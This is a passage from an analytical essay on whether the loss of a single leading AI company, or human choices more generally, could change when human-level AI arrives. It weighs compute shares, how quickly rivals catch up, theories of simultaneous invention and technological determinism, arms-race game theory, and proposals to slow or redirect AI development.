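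These results assume that one group's work is worth as much as any other's, that nobody makes up the missing share and that everyone else's effort keeps growing at the assumed rate until the milestone. Growth of 49 per cent a year for 20 years would multiply effort about 3,000-fold, which is hard to believe. If effort grew at that rate for five years and then levelled off, losing a fifth of it would lengthen a 20-year wait to 24.3 years. How much one company can change a distant date therefore depends heavily on how long the rapid growth lasts.

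### How large the leading companies are

Compute is the easiest part of a company's effort to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The last two columns of the table apply the delay formula for a distant date to each company, assuming that its share of the five developers' total compute disappeared and nobody replaced it.

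| Developer | Compute (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Share of the five | Delay at 49% growth | Delay at tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 10 months | 4 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 9 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 6 months | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 5 months | 2 months |
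| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 3 months | 1 month |

These delays are probably overestimated if many other organisations also contribute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent, and the combined share of all five developers at less than half. If the calculation uses OpenAI's share of the world total, the delay at 49 per cent growth falls to three to five months. But much of the other compute is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or run finished models, so it adds little to research on more capable AI.

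OpenAI also used about half of its own compute in 2025 to serve customers. If its rivals divided their compute differently, its share of research could be well above or below 28 per cent.

Talent may be more concentrated than compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Both could afford the experiments, and the companies with the most compute can also pay researchers the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A company with a fifth of the compute might therefore produce more than a fifth of the important ideas.

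### What rivals would take over

The people and chips behind the missing effort would still exist, although the calculation treats that effort as lost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI closed, the owners of its data centres would look for another tenant.

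Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, had less use for the chips in its Colossus data centres and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to a competitor, Anthropic. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year.

People can move even faster. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within days, so we don't know how much work the move would have interrupted. Microsoft would have had to rebuild OpenAI's software and working habits. But if a company supplied a fifth of all effort and rivals took over three quarters of its work, only 5 per cent of the total would be missing,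 and the delay at 49 per cent growth would shrink from 0.56 years to about seven weeks.

Duplicated work can reduce the loss further. If two companies keep the same discovery secret, the world still has it after one of them closes. More generally, larger numbers of researchers tend to duplicate each other's work, which reduces the loss when total effort is constant. If progress depends on the square root of effort, losing a fifth of that effort slows progress by 11 per cent instead of 20, and a 20-year wait becomes 22.4 years instead of 25. When effort is growing, the delay to a distant date is still about 0.56 years, because the number of researchers takes just as long to return to its original level.

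An organisation that publishes its research makes everyone else more productive. Google did a small part of the world's AI research in 2017, but by publishing the transformer it gave every competitor a better way to train language models. Counting Google's researchers or chips would miss most of that contribution. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have gained a longer lead while the field as a whole moved more slowly.

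The calculation is hardest for a rare breakthrough. If human-level AI needed the transformer and nobody else would have found anything as good for three years, then losing the team of eight could have delayed it by up to three years. If another design would have worked nearly as well, the delay would have been short. Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a substitute that was slightly worse in 2017 might have become a serious handicap by 2026. But translation systems already used a form of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and other groups might have developed the transformer soon afterwards.

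### How quickly others catch up

Leads among the top companies have been short. The table shows seven OpenAI models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index and, for each, the first model from another developer to match it, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.6 |
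| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 |

OpenAI held the top score for about 86 per cent of the time from March 2023 to June 2026, but after GPT-4 a competitor generally needed only a few months to match its best model. Most scores have margins of error of a few points, so the exact date of each match is uncertain. For example, competitors took seven months to match o3's score, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three.

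People who use the models see small differences too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports scores from Arena, a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, ahead of xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. These votes may not reveal differences in the skills that matter most for research.

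Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag is often longer on harder or less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of assembling furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

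Developers of open models are nonetheless catching up sooner after each major advance. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared models from three periods, using a different set of benchmarks for each. They found that the time open models took to match a period's first closed model halved from one period to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and five or six months to match the first models that worked reliably as agents. But although the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, they still preferred Claude for their daily work.

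Gaps between countries are similar in size. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since the start of 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Followers save time because they know what is possible and often how to do it. OpenAI published few details of its first reasoning model, o1, but several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek,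 Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

The time a competitor takes to catch up is therefore a poor measure of how far the leader brought a development forward. If DeepSeek built a reasoning model four months after OpenAI because OpenAI had shown that the idea worked, then without OpenAI it might have taken years. If DeepSeek was already close, OpenAI may have made only a few weeks' difference. OpenAI's lead lasted four months in both cases, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is correct.

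### Making everyone else spend more

A company can also affect the date by changing what its competitors do. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 to strengthen its own research. According to Fortune (2026), the purchase scared Elon Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival, OpenAI, with Sam Altman. OpenAI later challenged Google with a technology Google had published.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the investment that followed was far larger than OpenAI's own. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Industry spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. OpenAI uses only 10 to 15 per cent of the compute, so other organisations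 account for most of the growth it set off.

Some of this growth would have happened without ChatGPT. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but had not released it. Another company would probably have launched a popular chatbot before long. If that had taken a year and led to the same boom, each later level of spending would have arrived a year later, and so would any milestone that depended mainly on that spending. By starting the boom, OpenAI could therefore have brought human-level AI forward by up to a year, more than the four to ten months that its own compute accounts for in the table of developers.

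Those short delays depend on the assumption in Kurzweil's equation that resources grow with time, whatever researchers achieve. The boom also undermines that assumption. Investors spent more after 2022 largely because they had seen what the models could do. Suppose instead that spending depends only on how far the technology has advanced. Losing a fifth of the effort then slows progress, which also delays the next increase in spending. Every stage takes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as long, so a 20-year wait again becomes 25 years, however fast spending is growing.

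Actual spending lies somewhere between these two cases. Investors respond to results, but also to interest rates and chip prices, and factories take time to expand. Losing a fifth of the effort at that growth rate would therefore cause a delay of at least about 0.56 years, if nobody replaces it and all work is equally useful. If a company disappeared, the others could even spend less because they would have one less competitor to fear, though they might spend more if they gained its customers.

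One company may matter more in the coming years than it does now. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips, and spending would have to more than double every year to keep up the present pace.

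The delay would be longer if a company supplied a larger share of the effort or if total effort grew more slowly. If one company supplied 40 per cent of all effort and the total grew by about 22 per cent a year, losing that company would delay a distant date by about 2.6 years. That is more than four times the delay from losing a fifth of the effort when total effort grows faster.

### If a company keeps its best AI to itself

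So far competitors have caught up partly because companies sell access to their best models, which lets rivals study them and train on their answers. A company could instead keep a model for its own research. Epoch AI expects AI's help with research to matter more over the next few years, and thinks it could widen the gap between companies even if their shares of compute stayed the same.

A company's lead could grow if AI speeds up its research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. Its rival reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken six months at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled. The rival now speeds up too, and remains three months behind on the calendar.

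A three-month lead would matter far more if progress were much faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what would happen once AI can do AI research itself. It gives about a 40 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into four months, and about a 10 per cent chance that at least ten years would. If the leader made three years of progress at an even pace over those four months, it would make 27 months' worth before a rival three months behind began its own speed-up. These odds depend on how strongly better AI speeds up further AI research, which nobody has measured well.

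The available data don't yet show leads growing in this way. METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, but up to June 2026 competitors were still matching OpenAI's best models within months. The average lag of open-weight models rose only from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. But public scores would not show a lead that a company kept secret, and they are weak evidence about models still in development.

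Secrecy is also expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 because customers could use its models, and that income helps to pay for chips. A company that withheld its best AI would have to persuade investors to fund it based on results that few people could see, while its competitors kept their customers and most of the world's compute.

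Even a company with a very large private lead might bring the date forward only a little. In the example, without the leader, the second company would still reach the same starting point three months later and could begin its own rapid progress, so human-level AI would be delayed by about three months. The delay would be much longer only if the rivals lacked the compute to start the process or depended on discoveries that the leader would have made.

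## The case that progress follows its own course

Losing a leading AI company would probably delay human-level AI by only months, because its rivals would do much of the same work. Technological determinism extends this reasoning to everyone, holding that technology develops by its own logic and that individual decisions hardly alter its course. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's law as a trend meant to prove that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

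"Inevitable" can mean that the Singularity will happen, that its date is fixed, or that its form is fixed. One of these claims can be true without the others, though people often treat them as one. For example, everyone will die, but for most people neither the date nor the cause is fixed. Kurzweil makes all three claims, since he expects the Singularity, dates it to 2045 and says people will merge with machines.

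### Evolution and the smooth curve

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", yet the totals form smooth curves. Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that he could not predict the fate of a particular project but could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010 or of reading DNA in 2012. He compared this to the predictable pressure of a gas.

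The comparison with a gas depends on averaging. Suppose the result of a single research project typically varies by 100 per cent. If *N* projects succeed or fail independently, their average varies by about 100/√*N* per cent, which is 10 per cent for a hundred projects and 1 per cent for ten thousand. A thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so its pressure hardly varies. But a war, a recession or a change of mood among investors affects many research projects at once. If every pair of projects has a correlation of 0.1, the average still varies by about 32 per cent, even with a very large number of projects.

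Kurzweil's curve stays smooth through two world wars and the Great Depression, which is evidence that such shocks have had little lasting effect on computing. The curve is weaker evidence about any particular date, because a delay of a few years would hardly show on a graph that covers more than fourteen powers of ten.

Even a perfectly smooth curve of progress wouldn't fix the date of the Singularity. A physicist can accurately predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume, but anyone can change the pressure with a flame or a piston. Likewise, in Kurzweil's equations, people can change the curve by spending more or less.

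Linking technological progress to biological evolution adds little to this case. In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re*, a critic objects that Kurzweil's graph of the history of life puts the Cambrian explosion and modern inventions on one curve, "as if these were all of a kind". Natural selection has no goal, and it has produced eyes many times but a species that builds computers only once. Kurzweil says that words like "destiny" describe where evolution ends up and are not the basis of his forecasts. He names economic competition as the main force behind technology, so the case partly depends on whether competition can drive technology as he expects.

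### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with almost identical designs for a telephone. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can predict what the invention will be.

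(Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself, among them Auguste Comte and Friedrich Engels. Merton went further than they had, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the chemist Henry Cavendish as one of his examples. Many of Cavendish's findings were unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them again.

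In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. Kelly (2010) suggests that if we could replay history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

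Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of multiple discoveries show that several people can have the same idea but not how often they do, because the lists leave out everything that only one person found. Studies that begin with all the work in a field give much lower rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, someone else would get there first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers send almost every new protein structure to one database before publication, separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9 per cent of cases. Among American patents, the figure was only 0.02 per cent.

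Clancy then estimates how long the world might wait for an idea if the only person working on it gave it up. He assumes that the chance of somebody else completing it is the same every year. The table extends his calculation.

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance that nobody makes it within 20 years | Wait until discovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
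| 10% | 12% | 7 years |
| 30% | 0.1% | 2 years |

Ideas that look important beforehand belong near the bottom of the table because more people pursue them. In one data set, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. The inventions people remember are mostly ones that many people wanted, which may explain why the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, found multiple invention "extremely common" when he reviewed the history of invention.

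Many people want human-level AI, so simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single person or company is indispensable to it. The evidence is weaker for the steps along the way. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. He cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it near the end of the Cold War. Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems, but nobody Diaconis had asked in America could help. A new training method for AI could be equally easy to miss.

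Simultaneous inventions are also weak evidence that an invention's date was fixed. Two people who invent the same thing in the same month have usually read the same books and bought the same materials, so both may be early or late for the same reason. Craftsmen were grinding lenses for spectacles by the end of the thirteenth century, but the telescope appeared only in 1608, when two Dutchmen applied for patents on it within weeks of each other. The telescope may have required better lenses, but we can't tell from the near tie whether more effort would have produced those lenses a century earlier.

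The jet engine, one of Barnett and colleagues' own examples, was delayed. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran one in the spring of 1937. But Whittle had applied for a patent on his design in 1930, and the British Air Ministry had declined to pay for its development. This delay is consistent with Merton's theory. He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem. Their attention depends partly on what others will fund. He also thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so without geniuses the same discoveries would come later.

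Isolated societies are a better test because they can't copy each other. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero and tax collectors, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. This supports the claim that similar problems lead to similar solutions. But people in Mexico began to write more than 2,000 years after people in Mesopotamia did, and the Aztecs had no iron tools, which counts against a fixed timetable.

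### The race that nobody can leave

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

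Kurzweil saw the commercial form of this at one of his companies, which sold speech recognition software. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and the company "couldn't even give those away" once they were two generations old. Competitors that fell behind went out of business, and the three that survived stayed close to one another in quality.

Vinge's argument can be modeled as a game between two countries, each of which can build superhuman AI or hold back. Suppose a country that builds alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage. If either country builds, there is also some chance of a disaster, in which both lose 90 points and any advantage disappears. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the average result for two levels of risk.

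| Choices | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | 5 for the builder, −14 for its rival | −10 for the builder, −26 for its rival |
| Both build | −4.5 each | −18 each |

When the risk is 5 per cent, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if its rival builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

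When the risk is 20 per cent, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, and it builds only if it expects the rival to build. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint once the risk passes 10 per cent, the point at which the possible gain from building alone equals the possible loss. Vinge was therefore wrong that fear can make no difference. If both governments fear a disaster enough, and each can trust the other to hold back, neither has a reason to start.

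Trust is easier if each side can inspect the other's data centres and respond before a secret project succeeds. It is also easier with few participants. If two countries each independently have a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, both will keep it about 90 per cent of the time. With ten countries, all will keep it only about 60 per cent of the time. Today only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, but better algorithms and cheaper chips let more organisations reach any given level of capability every year. An agreement will therefore need more participants the longer it has to last.

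The incentive also weakens when the prize is small or slow to arrive. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrain a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that would take decades to give anyone an advantage, such as human cloning. They think AI is different because it would quickly raise productivity in almost every kind of work. This describes the commercial prize reasonably well, but it leaves out the risk that the winner can't control what it has built.

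Competition can't produce a machine that is impossible to build, so Vinge began his claim with "if". He described a future in which single neurons turn out to compute far more than most researchers believed, which would mean the hardware of 1992 was as much as ten billion times too weak. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. In that case, he expected people to remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

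Fiercer competition brings the Singularity forward, so competition does not fix its date either. Vinge based his own range of 2005 to 2030 mainly on the trend in hardware. He also thought that having several routes to superhuman intelligence was a reason for confidence that one would succeed, but having more routes makes it less certain which one people will take. Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions".

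### If development never stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more cautious view, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease.

Simple probability makes this plausible. If people have a 1 per cent chance of achieving a capability each year, they have a 63 per cent chance of achieving it within a century and a more than 99.99 per cent chance within a thousand years. If the annual chance recovers after a temporary ban, the ban only delays the result.

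But if the annual chance of success starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, people have only about a 19 per cent chance of ever achieving the capability, even though their efforts never stop completely. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "effectively cease" means.

Bostrom's conjecture supports only the claim that the Singularity will happen eventually, which could mean 2045 or the year 3000, and it supports that claim only if superhuman AI is possible. It also concerns capabilities, such as solving problems better than any person can, and leaves open whether a computer or an enhanced human brain provides them. Nobody can refute it by observation, because people may still obtain any capability they have failed to obtain so far. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom, in the same work, thought it likely but not certain that current trends would continue and that superintelligence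 would be feasible.

### A future already written

Barnett and colleagues go much further than Bostrom. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and expect much the same inventions to arrive in a similar order and by similar means, whatever people choose now. They picture inventions as a "tech tree", in which each one depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Such a tree limits the order of inventions, but not how long each step takes.

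The essay concedes that people have a choice about when full automation arrives. It accepts that they may be able to delay a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, though not to give it up. It also says that Mechanize can either hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable", which implies that the date is not fixed.

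The essay makes a stronger case about the form technology will take. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there. Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them. If they are right, this would count against Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines, because a person with a brain implant is still one person. Kurzweil and Barnett's group both think competition decides the outcome, but they expect it to favour different kinds of technology.

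Critics of the essay mostly attack its claim that people can't steer technological progress. Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues for differential development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very well coordinated now, but points out that this could change, and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." On this view, explaining progress by technology's own momentum leaves out the companies, investors and governments that produce it.

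*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who is more of a determinist than most, accepts that the way people produce things largely shapes their society, but finds no evidence in the essay that a fully automated world would be a good one. An outcome can be certain without being desirable, and whether it is desirable still matters if people can delay it.

The table shows how far each argument supports each claim.

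| Argument | The Singularity will happen | Its date is fixed | Its form is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth totals | Some support, while the causes of growth continue | Only if nobody can change those causes | No support |
| Simultaneous invention | Good support for ideas that many people pursue | Almost no support | Some support, since similar problems have similar solutions |
| Competition | Good support if AI is possible and the prize outweighs the danger | No support, since a fiercer race is faster | Some support for whichever form competes best |
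| Completion conjecture | Good support if development continues and AI is possible | No support | No support |

Kurzweil's year therefore depends on his curve and on the assumption that people will keep paying for progress at a similar rate.

### Views of history

Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement is less technical than it looks. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. A transformationalist has to believe that intelligence need not be biological, that patterns from the distant past can predict the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini think scientific proof can't settle any of these questions.

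They illustrate the last one with a contest between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, grows steadily if the two multiply at the same rate, and approaches a Singularity if innovations multiply faster. Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite conclusions from much of the same historical data. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes his disagreement with optimists partly to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

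Fisher and Severini are right about forecasts that cover decades or all of history, but they go too far if they also mean the next few years. Whether the total elasticity of the AI research loop exceeds 1 is a factual question that doesn't depend on views about cosmic history, and AI companies could answer it much better than outsiders can.

Henry Adams shows how badly a view of history can mislead a forecaster. In 1909 he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the one before, measured in years. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit moved to about 2025, so the forecast depended heavily on where Adams ended that phase.

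The rule also depends on the unit of time. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, and the square root of that is 60, so the next phase would last five years instead of 17. Adams had started from the growth of coal production, which he thought had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that rate, production would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold. Kurzweil has far better data than Adams, and his equations give the same dates in any unit, but he too extends a curve from the technology of his day to the future of thought.

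Belief in such a forecast can also change what happens. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling the future that technology will bring "unstoppable". People who believe this have a strong reason to try to be first, much as chip companies turned Moore's forecast into a target.

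The game between two countries shows how this could work. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a government does better by building only if it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. Suppose both governments put that chance at 40 per cent, so both hold back. If an essay on inevitability then raises both estimates to 70 per cent, both will build, even though the technology and its dangers are the same.

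## The case that human choices set the pace

In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the investor Peter Thiel objects that Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress suggest a future in which "all you have to do is sit back, eat popcorn" and watch. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked him which number would show someone waking from a long nap that decades of slow technological progress had ended. Thiel answered that people would have to end the slowdown themselves, and that it would never end if everyone took the nap.

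Kurzweil doesn't expect everyone to nap either, but his dates depend on enough people choosing to carry on.

Thiel's evidence is that computing has advanced quickly while supersonic travel, space travel, energy and medicine have not. He blames much of this difference on regulation. By his estimate, starting a software company costs about $100,000, while getting a new drug approved in the United States costs about $1 billion. Failure then discourages people from entering fields such as nuclear engineering. Physics must also explain part of the contrast, because engineers could keep shrinking transistors, but an aeroplane still has to push the same air aside.

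Regulation affects Kurzweil's two dates differently. A company with enough chips can train a language model with few restrictions, but it needs permission from medical regulators to put electrodes into healthy brains. Governments could therefore delay the merger Kurzweil expects by 2045 without passing any new laws.

### Speed, direction and whether to build at all

People can change how fast a technology develops, which parts of it develop first, or whether anyone builds it. Investors who cut funding for AI would slow the whole field. A company could change the direction of its work by moving researchers from making models more capable to checking how they behave. A ban on AI systems that design their own successors would stop people from building them, at least where governments enforced it.

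In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts all of these as ways to slow down dangerous AI. She complains that people who fear AI are willing to attempt enormously difficult technical work to make it safe, yet dismiss a slowdown as too ambitious. She also thinks they tend to treat any economic pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint from progress in safety methods and from better risk evaluation. A company could become very good at measuring a danger and still never hold back because of it.

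### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to leave some technologies undeveloped. In *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a new kind of danger because their products might copy themselves. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large organisation, but he feared that knowledge alone would soon be enough to cause mass destruction. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that robots able to make evolved copies of themselves would soon follow.

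The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, in which tiny machines would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy rejected this defence, arguing that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, and that developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

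His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. These weapons would take enormous effort to create but be easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it never created them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) gives this research as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people condemn. Joy himself expected inspections to be harder for commercial technologies, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work without exposing companies' secrets.

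Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and says he helped to cause them, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody can cancel it like a single project. He also argued that a ban on the whole field would deny treatments to the sick, drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. In the 2001 essay, he added that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop progress towards intelligent machines.

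Kurzweil does accept what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment, which rules out particular products instead of whole fields. His example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another safeguard would require each machine to get its instructions from a secure central server before copying itself, so the operators could stop the copying by withholding them. He also supports government oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

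He relies on defences against the remaining dangers, and he gives computer viruses as a test case. He estimates that the harm they do is less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admits that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but expects people to respond far more strongly to a deadly threat. That is probably true, but a strong response helps only if it comes in time, because deaths, unlike lost computer files, can't be undone with a backup.

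Kurzweil concedes that engineers can agree not to build machines that replicate in the wild, which implies that competition doesn't force people to build everything they can. He and Joy disagree about how broad a ban can be before it fails.

He took the same position on AI in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil (2023) wrote in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* that he hadn't signed because the criterion was too vague and those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused its training. According to The Guardian (2023), the letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies and said he had never expected the letter to stop them.

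### Protective technologies first

Defences like Kurzweil's have to arrive before the threats do. Drago argued for differential development, which here would mean developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, without necessarily delaying either.

Suppose that AI able to break into most computer systems is ten years away, and AI able to secure them is twelve years away. That leaves two dangerous years. If research on defence goes 25 per cent faster, it finishes in 12/1.25 = 9.6 years and the gap disappears. Slowing research on attack by a sixth would also close the gap, by delaying the AI that can break into systems until year twelve.

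But research on defence may also help attackers. If the extra work speeds up attack research by 10 per cent, the dangerous AI arrives in 10/1.1 = 9.1 years, and half a year of danger remains.

In AI, safety and capability are hard to separate. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on safety has mostly been intertwined with general progress in AI. For example, training models on human feedback helped make them follow people's wishes and was also key to the first AI assistants. Reasoning models were much more capable than earlier models, and their written reasoning gave researchers a new way to watch for bad behaviour.

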